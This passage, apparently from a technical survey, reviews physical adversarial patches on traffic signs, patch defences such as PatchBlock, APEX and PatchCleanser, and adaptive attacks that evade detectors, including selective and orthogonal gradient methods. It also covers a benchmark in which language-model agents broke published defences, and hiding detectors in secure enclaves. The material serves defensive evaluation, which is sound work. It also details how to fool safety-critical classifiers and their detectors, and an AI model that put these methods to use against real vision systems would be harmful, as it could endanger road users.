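*M* is a mask that limits the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates or shrinks the pattern to match the sign's appearance in photograph *i*. *J* is the loss for the attacker's label *t*, so a low value means the classifier gives that label. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the λ term keeps the pattern small.

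In the stationary test, the classifier gave the attacker's label at all 15 combinations of angle and distance, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet. Eykholt and colleagues then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of these frames, whereas the classifier labelled every frame of an unaltered sign correctly.

The attackers had built the classifier, knew its parameters, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, all advantages a vandal would lack. When the crops were partly random, the share of pictures given the attackers' chosen label fell to 70%, though 90% were still mislabeled.

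More recent tests of these attacks have had mixed results. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used the RP2 attack to design two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary networks, each tested on photographs from four distances, identified the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases, while versions trained with a more robust method did so in 12. However, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used published attacks to try to hide signs from four commercial car models, and the attacks failed in 28 of 30 tests.

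### PatchBlock

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) searches for image regions with unusual statistics. It runs between the camera and the classifier and requires no information about the classifier or the patch.

PatchBlock first slides a window 50 pixels wide across the image to cut it into chunks. It then measures how closely each chunk is related to its neighbours, using mutual information:

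I(P; N) = Σ p(u, v) log[ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

where p(u, v) is how often pixel value *u* in the chunk occurs together with value *v* in the neighbouring chunk. The result is 0 if one value gives no information about the other. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene are usually related in similar ways, and a patch disturbs this pattern. Comparing chunks only with their neighbours, not with the whole image, cut the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

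Next, an isolation forest picks out the unusual chunks. This is a collection of decision trees that keep splitting the data into smaller groups. An unusual chunk ends up alone after far fewer splits than an ordinary one. Standard isolation forests split at random, but PatchBlock chooses the splits that separate the values most clearly, so it needs fewer splits.

Finally, PatchBlock simplifies the suspicious chunks with singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by importance. PatchBlock keeps enough of the most important patterns to retain 85–90% of the information and drops the rest, which should remove much of the detail that the attack depends on. The classifier then receives the repaired image.

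Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on a laptop and two small computers for embedded AI. These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs with the Google Adversarial Patch, an early printable patch:

| Device | Accuracy without patch | With patch | With patch and PatchBlock | PatchBlock's time per image | Classifier's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda Tensorbook (laptop) | 79.5% | 3.0% | 68.7% | 74 ms | 18 ms |
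| Jetson Orin | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 204 ms | 61 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 78.6% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 318 ms | 72 ms |

A vision transformer, a newer type of network, recovered best, with its accuracy rising from almost zero to about 78%. Against LAVAN, another patch attack, the same network reached 73% on two of the devices but 83% on the Orin Nano. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute differences between devices to random samples of 1,000 images, but they say this sampling causes variations of about 1%, which leaves the 10-point gap unexplained.

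PatchBlock was also tested against a patch that hides people from YOLOv4, a model that finds and labels objects in a scene. On the INRIA photographs, PatchBlock raised performance from 14.28% to 92.86%. These figures match 2 and 13 successes out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The larger images took 1.4 seconds each on the Orin Nano.

PatchBlock runs on the main processor and the classifier runs on the graphics processor, so the two can work at the same time, but the classifier cannot process images faster than PatchBlock repairs them. At 318 milliseconds per image, the Orin Nano could process about three frames a second, or one in ten of the roadside camera's frames.

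PatchBlock reportedly uses 15.83 joules per batch, compared with 20.57 for ODDR and 48.87 for Jedi, two earlier patch defences. Its batches contain two to four images, so if the energy test used the same sizes, each image took roughly 4 to 8 joules. The power readings came from the laptop, but the running time reported with them (0.317 seconds) matches the Orin Nano, so the energy use on a small device is uncertain.

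PatchBlock's more basic limitation as a detector is that it repairs images without raising an alarm. It ranks the chunks of each image and simplifies a fixed share of them, so it alters even ordinary frames. An engineer who wants an alarm would have to set a threshold on the anomaly score and measure the false positive rate, which the paper does not report. In a preprint, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence strategy, but the patches in their published tests were not designed to evade PatchBlock.

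### APEX

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents APEX, a much heavier system that protects object-detection models. It aims to find patches that are tiny, irregular in shape or similar to the background. In a large image, such patches can be hard to detect from the statistics of the whole scene.

APEX therefore narrows the search first. An object-detection model gives each object it finds a confidence score and normally discards objects that score below about 0.5. A patch that hides a person pushes the person's score below that limit but rarely to zero. APEX lowers the limit to 0.1 and examines only the regions that then appear.

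APEX computes two heatmaps within each region. The first shows the mutual information between neighbouring blocks in a blurred copy of the image, where natural texture fades but the strong colours of a patch remain. APEX adjusts these values for local complexity, because plain surfaces have low values even without a patch. The second heatmap marks abrupt changes in the direction and strength of edges at three image scales.

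APEX averages the two heatmaps and keeps the highest 15% of values. The Segment Anything Model, a neural network, divides the image into segments, and APEX treats a segment as a patch if the kept values cover more than 70% of it. Another network, LaMa, then replaces the patch with plausible background.

Both systems rely on mutual information. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report abnormally high values where there is a patch, while Wang, Ni and colleagues expect a sharp drop between a patch and its surroundings. The systems process images differently, so both descriptions may be right. Before setting a threshold, an engineer should check whether a patch raises or lowers the value in footage from the camera that will be used.

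In digital tests with the YOLOv3 model, APEX raised mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds and labels objects, from 38.5% to 90.2% against AdvPatch, a printable pattern that hides people. Against LAP, whose patches look like natural objects such as flowers, the score rose from 15.7% to 76.8%. APEX located 82% of the AdvPatch patches and 62% of the LAP patches. PAD, the best of the three other methods compared, located 69% and 40%.

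In the physical tests, volunteers wore a printed AdvPatch 28 centimetres wide while a handheld camera filmed them from 1 and 3 metres. The patch was fairly weak even without a defence, succeeding in only 19% to 30% of cases, depending on the model and distance. APEX reduced this to between 1.0% and 3.7%. Jedi did almost as well. With YOLOv3 at 3 metres, for example, the patch succeeded in 2.1% of cases against Jedi and 1.9% against APEX. APEX's advantage on real patches is therefore much smaller than its digital results suggest.

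Lighting made little difference. With YOLOv3 at 3 metres, the attack succeeded in 1.9% of cases in a hallway and 3.2% outdoors, with a high of 4.0% on a balcony. Clothing had a larger effect. Success rates rose to 6.3% with stripes and 7.0% with checks.

Wang, Ni and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

- abstract paintings, whose colours and brushstrokes resemble patches;
- blurry infrared images;
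- extremely dark scenes;
- patches shaped like the object that the model is looking for.

On paintings, APEX still cut the attack's success rate from 71.5% to 17.7%, but its false positive rate was 27.5%, compared with 5.6% on ordinary AdvPatch images. A false positive here is an image in which APEX marks too large an area outside the real patch, so these rates do not measure how often it would raise an alarm over an unaltered scene.

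APEX took 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. Its three stages together used about 8.6 GB of graphics memory. Using eight cards to process different images in parallel cut the average to 1.2 seconds per image, but it does not shorten the wait for any single image.

### Covering part of the image

Another approach is to cover part of the image and run the classifier again. If the label changes when a small square hides one corner of the sign, that corner had an unusual influence on the result. This method requires no prior information about what a patch looks like, and under certain conditions its results come with a mathematical guarantee.

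*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a set of overlapping masks, large enough that at least one completely covers a patch of the assumed size wherever it is. It classifies the image once under each mask and, if all the labels agree, returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, pairs it with each of the other masks in turn, and classifies the image with both applied. If the minority label stays the same for every pair, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

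The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks before the attacker adds a patch. One mask must cover the patch, and with that mask in place the label stays correct whatever the second mask hides. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label. A wrong label therefore cannot pass the test, and it cannot win as the majority either, because the correct minority label would pass first.

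On ImageNet, this condition held for 62.1% of test images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. For those images, no patch of that size can change the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The guarantee does not cover individual frames from a live camera, because checking the condition requires the correct label and an unaltered image. It also does not apply if the patch is larger than assumed.

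This method is slow because it runs the classifier repeatedly. With 36 masks, an ordinary frame needs at least 36 runs, or 1,080 a second for the roadside camera. If the labels disagree, the total can reach 666 runs per frame, one for each single mask and each pair of masks. An attacker could presumably cause disagreements on purpose to overload a small device. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured 672 milliseconds per image in their most accurate configuration. Using fewer, larger masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds, but the share of images with a guarantee fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

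Traffic signs are difficult because a mask can hide the only part that distinguishes one sign from another, such as the digits on speed limits of 30, 50 and 80. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 could guarantee correct predictions for only 4.8% of German sign images. Training the network on images with pairs of masks already in place raised this to 60.0%. The guarantee covers a digital patch on 2.4% of the image, far smaller than the bars that covered 19% of the speed-limit sign.

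A detector that only needs to raise an alarm can stop after the first round. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly with each mask applied on its own, a patch of the assumed size either makes the masked predictions disagree or leaves the label correct. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, uses a similar idea. When Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal tested it on ImageNet, its guarantee covered up to 74.3% of images, but an attacker can force it to raise alarms constantly.

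A masking detector would also raise false alarms on signs. When Saxena and colleagues trained a smaller network normally, a mask over the centre caused errors on 50–59% of images, compared with about 3% for a mask at the border. The labels would therefore disagree on more than half of unaltered signs, so the detector needs a classifier with mask-aware training.

Newer designs reduce the number of runs. In *CertMask* (2025), the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, not to its square. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) limits how much of the image each internal feature depends on. If each feature covers *r* pixels across, neighbouring features are *s* pixels apart and the patch is *p* pixels wide, the patch can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features in each direction. For *p* = 32, *r* = 33 and *s* = 8, a patch on an image 224 pixels wide can affect at most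 8 of the 24 features in each direction, or 64 of 576 in total. The defence can then mask features instead of pixels and repeat only the last part of the network. PatchCURE's fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network, but their guarantees are weaker than PatchCleanser's.

### Comparing frames and cameras

A real sign should get the same label from one moment to the next and from different viewpoints. *AD²* (2026) uses this principle to train a detector for self-driving cars. The detector combines images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and looks for inconsistencies.

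Comparing predictions across frames or cameras should work best against an attack that affects only one camera or a few frames. A sticker appears in every frame and to every camera. In the drive-by test of the stop sign, the model gave 84.8% of sampled frames the attacker's label, so a majority vote would also have chosen it. The roadside camera is even easier to attack because its distance and angle never change.

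The value of memory also depends on the attacker's aim. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, an attack that works 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of hiding the sign at all ten. But a fake sign needs to fool the car just once, and one that works only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so over ten moments.

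### Which methods could run in a small enclave?

The measurements above come from ordinary processors and graphics cards, so we can only infer how they apply to enclaves. PatchBlock looks like the best fit for a small enclave. It needs no graphics processor, neural network or access to the classifier's activations, and the Jetson boards have Arm processors. But its speed depends on running several processor cores in parallel, and its memory use is unknown. If the enclave had only one core, PatchBlock might be able to check only an occasional frame.

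APEX is far too large for a small enclave and would need something like a GPU TEE in a data centre.

Masking adds almost nothing to the enclave's storage if the classifier is already there, but even the first round multiplies the computation by 36. Masking could suit a small classifier that checks one frame every few seconds, which may be enough to detect a sticker that stays on a sign for days. PatchCURE's faster versions avoid most of the repeated work, but the owner would have to replace the classifier with a purpose-built one. Comparing video from several cameras requires the enclave to receive an authentic stream from each, which is harder to arrange than the comparison itself.

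## How well do detectors hold up against attackers who know them?

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from tests in which the attacker fooled the classifier but ignored the detector. A real attacker may know about the detector and design an input to evade it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The strictest tests give the attacker every parameter of both the classifier and the detector, including any that an enclave might be able to hide.

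### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An adaptive attacker wants an image x′ that meets three conditions:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) = t and s(x′) < τ.

The first two are the usual conditions for an adversarial example with a chosen wrong label *t*. The third keeps the detector's score *s* below its threshold τ. PGD already enforces the size limit, but it follows the gradient of a single quantity, so the attacker has to combine the other two conditions somehow. The obvious way is to add them up and minimise

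J(f(x′), t) + λ·s(x′),

where *J* is again the loss for the attacker's label and λ sets how much the detector counts.

This sum can reward progress that the attacker doesn't need. Suppose the roadside camera's detector has a threshold of 0.8 and the attacker wants a stop sign to read as a speed limit. Here are three invented candidates, all within the permitted range:

| Image | Loss *J* for "speed limit" | Label | Detector's score | Outcome |
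|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | Stop | 0.10 | Fails, because the label is still correct |
| B | 0.60 | Speed limit | 0.78 | Succeeds |
| C | 0.05 | Speed limit | 0.95 | Fails, because the detector flags it |

Only image B is a successful attack, but no value of λ gives it the lowest sum. Its sum is lower than A's only if λ is below about 2.06, and lower than C's only if λ is above about 3.24.

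Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this problem perturbation waste. Image A has used its permitted change to push the detector's score far below the threshold, leaving none to change the label. Their remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time. Each step lowers only *J* if the label is not yet *t*, and only *s* if it is. Starting from image C, the attack would lower the detector's score and target the classifier again only if the label went back to "stop".

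Alternating steps can still undo each other, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. Orthogonal projected gradient descent therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If *a* is the direction that lowers *J* fastest and *b* the direction that lowers *s* fastest, the step towards the wrong label becomes

a − (a·b / b·b) b.

For a two-pixel image with *a* = (3, 1) and *b* = (−2, 1), *a*·*b* = −5, so a step along *a* would raise the detector's score. The corrected step is (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). It is at right angles to *b*, so a small step in this direction leaves the detector's score almost unchanged but still lowers *J*.

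### The record from 2017 to 2021

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge. Five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data.

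Since their attacks nearly always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner measured how much larger the perturbation had to be to evade each detector, using the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). One detector added an "adversarial" label to an MNIST classifier and caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A detector that used the activations of a CIFAR-10 network raised the distance from 0.169 to 0.227, and people still couldn't see the change.

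The kernel density method of Feinman and colleagues held up better on MNIST, where the distance rose to 3.81 and people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it didn't work at all, because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the original images. Dropout uncertainty was the most resistant. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with 60% of the images still detected. They then fixed several random dropout patterns and looked for one perturbation that fooled the network under all of them, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this required about five times the usual distortion, but the distortion was still invisible.

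One of the ten detectors relied on a quirk of the MNIST digit images. It used principal component analysis, which represents each image as a combination of patterns found in the data, and adversarial digits made unusual use of the rarest patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit. Border pixels are nearly always exactly zero in ordinary images, but typical attacks made them slightly positive. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, adversarial and ordinary images did not differ in this way.

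By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them, mostly because the designers had constructed their own adaptive attacks badly.

A detector called The Odds are Odd, for example, adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's raw scores change unusually. This detects standard attacks because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while CW stops so close to the boundary between labels that noise easily changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image with the target label and altered the attacked image until its raw scores matched those of the ordinary one. The detection rate fell from the 71.4% reported in the original paper to 17%, and to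 zero when the attack also averaged over the detector's random noise.

Another detector accepted an image only if noise didn't change the model's answer and a standard attack could change it in a few steps. This meant the image could be neither too close to the model's decision boundary nor too far from it. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then used a binary search between it and the original image to find a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

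Some defences kept part of their robustness under stronger attacks. One of them, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, trains a separate detector for each label on adversarial examples. The designers tested one version with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors, although only the predicted label's detector mattered. Correcting this reduced robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attack fails, from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. A better attack on another version reduced it from 55% to 37%, which is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

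Bryniarski and colleagues then used their two methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the better result of the two, with no pixel changing by more than 1% of its range:

| Detector | What it examines | Attack success in the original paper | New attack, 5% false positives | New attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Similarity to deliberately planted weaknesses | 2% | 100% | 93% |
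| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| SID | Disagreement with a wavelet network | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At the more usual limit of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, all four attacks succeeded every time at a false positive rate of 5%. SID, the detector by Tian and colleagues, had done well against ordinary CW attacks. Orthogonal steps were not always better than selective steps, succeeding in 37% of cases on Dense Layer Analysis while selective steps succeeded in 83%. For steganalysis, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's final stage with a small neural network, so that result applies less directly to the original detector. The CIFAR-10 attacks took a few minutes on a single graphics card.

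### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than thirty published defences had failed under later analysis by March 2025. It also tested whether language-model agents could break defences. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations without help, although Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand. Another agent broke 75% of a set of simplified exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Much stronger models exist now than in early 2025, so a designer can't count on attackers lacking the skill to break a defence.

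Adaptive tests have become routine in papers on detectors. *USAD* (2026) uses the joint objective, in which the attacker maximises a loss minus the detector's statistic. *GeoDetect* (2026) includes selective gradient descent among its attacks, and *GraphRectify* (2026) attacks the classifier and detector together in its final evaluation.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give the clearest recent comparison in *Learning to Verify* because they attacked each detector through its own score. They tested four simple detectors: the classifier's confidence, an "energy" score computed from all its raw outputs, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on activations. On three datasets, 97% to 100% of successful adversarial examples got past these detectors.

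Their own detector did better. It is a copy of the classifier, called a verifier, trained on attacks that target both models together. The detection score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. With perturbations limited to 8/255 and about 5% false positives, 51–57% of attacks got through. Training on adaptive attacks accounts for nearly all of this improvement. Without it, the bypass rate in a CIFAR-10 test rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) similarly trains a detector against selective and orthogonal attacks.

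A bypass rate of about half is progress, but the rate varies with the allowed false positive rate, the attack and the dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught 22–29% of PGD attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far switched to a CW-style attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, about 95% of attacks got through on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, compared with 38% on STL-10.

Image size may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. An attack with a limit of 3.0 can therefore make much larger changes than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 images have 27,648 values at their original size, and the same calculation gives 5.2, which is above 3.0. If image size is the reason, the verifier can handle new attack methods but not changes larger than those it was trained on.

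### A detector implies a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a reason for this record. He proves that one can use a detector that is robust up to a distance ε to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. This classifier must correctly label every altered image within ε/2 and cannot raise an alarm instead.

Take ε = 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual scale of 256. For an original image *x*, a robust detector passes *x* with the correct label. It also flags every altered image within 8 levels of *x* that the model mislabels. Now an attacker changes *x* by up to 4 levels per value and submits the result, x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

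1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the image passes, the classifier returns its label, which must be correct because x̂ is within 8 levels of *x*.
2. If the detector flags x̂, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of x̂ for one that passes.
3. The search must find something, because *x* itself is within 4 levels of x̂ and passes.
4. Whichever image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from *x*. Every mislabelled image in that range gets flagged, so the label of an image that passes must be correct.

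This classifier would take too much computation to run in practice. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move to any of nine levels, so a full search covers 9³⁰⁷² images. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits robust classifiers.

The proof is therefore useful as a plausibility check. Suppose a paper reports that a model with a detector withstands attacks of 8/255 on 90% of CIFAR-10 images. This implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known at the time reached about 79% without extra data. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Several are methods whose detection rates looked good in ordinary tests:

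| Method | Data | Distance ε | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | At least 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | At least 67% | 54% |

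These figures are based on the assumption that each paper's detection rate against fixed attacks holds against every attack. If that were true, the designers would have made an unrecognized breakthrough in classification. It is much more likely that stronger attacks would get through.

Detection can still be useful under the theorem. A robust classifier at 4/255 also implies a detector at 8/255, so letting a defence raise an alarm can double the distance it covers. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a practical detector reaches 37% at 8/255.

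Tramèr also leaves open whether unlimited computation could make classifiers more robust, in which case a good detector would be less surprising. The proof doesn't cover patches, because Step 4 adds two distances, and the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't add in this way. For example, two small patches in opposite corners don't make one patch of twice the size.

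### When the strongest attack is impractical

Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every mislabelled image within the distance as a failure, even if no attacker could find it or present it to the camera. A detector that fails by this standard may still be useful if it makes attacks difficult.

If 57% of attempts get past Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, for example, and attempts are independent, an attacker needs fewer than two attempts on average. The verifier therefore hardly hinders someone who can submit images freely, but it is more useful if the first alarm brings a guard or locks an account.

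Physical attacks leave less room to adapt. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) retested patch defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD, the closest rival to APEX in locating patches. PAD looks for properties that patches generally have, and an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. According to the same paper, the randomness of another defence, DIFFender, makes adaptive attacks harder to train. This is weaker evidence of robustness, because Tramèr and colleagues defeated The Odds are Odd by averaging over its randomness.

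Restricting attackers' access can also help. An attacker who sees only the labels has to submit thousands of similar images to find a small perturbation, and a stateful detector keeps a record of earlier inputs to look for such a series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested two label-only attacks on ImageNet. They succeeded in 35% and 55% of cases against Blacklight, an older stateful detector, with averages of 23,075 and 41,073 queries. Neither attack succeeded against the paper's new detector. An attacker can submit 23,075 queries in about 13 minutes at 30 frames a second, so limiting the query rate would not be enough without a record of earlier inputs.

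An adaptive attack called OARS got past the new detector, but only by adding a lot of noise, which according to the paper defeats the purpose of the attack. That holds if a person looks at the images, but if only a machine processes them, the attacker may not care how noisy they are.

Attackers can also avoid queries by preparing the input on a substitute model. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, against systems that look for faults and theft in data from electric-vehicle chargers. Their attacker had access to the data but not the target model, and could change only continuous measurements, within valid ranges. With a perturbation limit of 0.11, one target's detection rate fell from 92.1% to 83.5%; at 0.31, it was 68.5%. The restrictions on changes weakened the attack but did not stop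 it. Existing detectors of adversarial inputs did not work reliably across models and attacks, though adding a small set of slightly altered examples to the training data improved detection considerably.

### What a fair evaluation includes

In a fair test, the evaluator states what the attacker knows and can change, then attacks the classifier and detector together. The evaluator should use several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. Suppose two attacks each fool the system on 40% of images, with no overlap. Averaging the results suggests that 60% of images are safe, but an attacker who can choose between the two attacks succeeds on 80%.

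A failed attack may simply be faulty. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre after fixing one line of its code, and it lists warning signs in Sabre's original evaluation. For example, the model was more accurate against 100 steps of PGD than against one step of FGSM, although the longer attack should do more damage. The evaluation also lacked an adaptive attack, a gradient-free attack, a test with random noise of the same size, and trials with parts of the defence removed.

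An evaluation should report the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, for which Carlini and Wagner suggest 1%. They also recommend testing on data more complex than MNIST and releasing source code. Tramèr asks for the combined robust accuracy of the classifier and detector, for comparison with the best robust classifiers at half the perturbation distance. The experience with the verifier is also a reason to test perturbations of several kinds and sizes, including some larger than those used in training.

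*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on the paper's evaluation checklist. Test results also apply only to the version of the detector that was attacked. If engineers shrink a detector to fit an enclave, or change its threshold, they need to attack the new version too.

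## Does hiding a detector inside an enclave make it harder to evade?

Most of the attacks that broke published detectors used gradients, and computing those gradients requires the weights of the classifier and the detector. An enclave can keep those weights secret, so putting a detector in one should weaken such attacks, even when the attacker only alters inputs.

Hiding a detector inside an enclave makes it harder to evade, because attackers who can't read the weights have to do more work, which the owner may notice. But an enclave runs the same calculation as an ordinary processor, so the same images get past the detector. Secrecy helps only as long as attackers can't find those images without the weights and can't get the weights out of the enclave.

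### Pelta: hiding the first layers

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) tested the argument on classifiers in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*. Their system, Pelta, is for federated learning, in which many devices train copies of one model on their own data and a server combines the results. Every participant holds a full copy of the model, so a dishonest participant can read the weights from memory, design stickers that fool the model, and put them on road signs so that other participants' cars misread the signs.

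TrustZone may offer only about 30 MB of protected memory, while a large transformer often exceeds 500 MB. Pelta therefore puts only the first steps of the network in the enclave. If *u* is the output of those steps, the chain rule of calculus splits the gradient that the attacker wants into two factors:

∇ₓJ = (∂u/∂x)ᵀ ∇ᵤJ.

The attacker can still compute ∇ᵤJ, how the loss depends on *u*, from the layers outside the enclave. Pelta hides ∂u/∂x, which links *u* to the pixels, along with the weights and intermediate values that would reveal it.

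Suppose a model computes u = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 in a hidden step, where x₁ and x₂ are the two pixels of an image, and raising *u* produces the wrong label. The attacker should raise x₁ and lower x₂, but without knowing the weights 3 and −2, they can only guess the direction for each pixel. With thousands of pixels, about half the guesses would be wrong, so the effects of the changes would mostly cancel out, as they do with random noise.

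For a vision transformer, the hidden steps cut the image into patches, multiply each patch by a matrix and add values that mark its position. For a ResNet, they are the first convolution, normalisation and activation. For Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large networks related to ResNet, they are the first convolution and the padding after it.

Queyrut and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets, all of which the model had classified correctly beforehand. Besides FGSM, PGD and CW, they used the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of PGD that carries over part of its direction from earlier steps, and APGD, which adjusts its own step size. In place of the hidden factor, the attacker used a randomly initialised upsampling step that spreads ∇ᵤJ back over the pixels. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each model still classified correctly, without and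 with Pelta, when no pixel value could change by more than about 8/255:

| Model | FGSM | PGD | MIM | CW | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 57.2% → 99.3% | 1.2% → 99.2% | 6.2% → 98.7% | 0% → 99.1% | 0% → 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 38.6% → 91.2% | 0% → 96.2% | 0.3% → 97.3% | 0% → 95.8% | 0% → 88.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 23.9% → 75.6% | 0% → 81.3% | 0% → 95.9% | 0% → 95.2% | 0% → 57.1% |
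| BiT-M-R101x3 | 84.8% → 90.9% | 0% → 74.1% | 0% → 83.1% | 0% → 98.0% | 0% → 57.3% |

On ImageNet, with a limit twice as large, the shielded models kept between 67% and 87% accuracy against APGD. The convolutional networks did worst on CIFAR-10, where APGD fooled them on about 43% of images even though part of its gradient was a guess. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that the output of BiT's first convolution keeps the layout of the image, so spreading its gradient over the pixels still gives the attack a useful direction. They conclude that such networks need more layers in the enclave.

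The Pelta experiments also included a pair of models, a transformer and a BiT network, with one picked at random to classify each image. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack targets both at once. On CIFAR-10, the pair classified 27.2% of the attacked images correctly without Pelta and 98.8% with it, about the same as against random noise. With only the transformer shielded, the figure was 49.7%, because the attack then concentrated on BiT, whose accuracy fell to 0.3%. A system with a hidden detector and an exposed classifier has a similar weakness, because the attacker can fool the classifier using ordinary gradients and only has to guess about the detector.

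Pelta needs little memory, an estimated 12 to 15 MB for the ImageNet versions of the transformers and 65 to 322 KB for those of the BiT networks. But Queyrut and colleagues did not run it in an enclave. They simulated the shield by withholding the hidden values from the attacker, estimated the memory by adding up the sizes of those values, and did not measure speed. They also assumed the enclave leaks nothing, and say Pelta offers no defence against black-box attacks.

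Few other tests of this kind exist. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about a third of the research on attacks covers adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addresses them. The review excluded work on training, which may be why it does not count Pelta as an exception.

### Attacks without the hidden gradient

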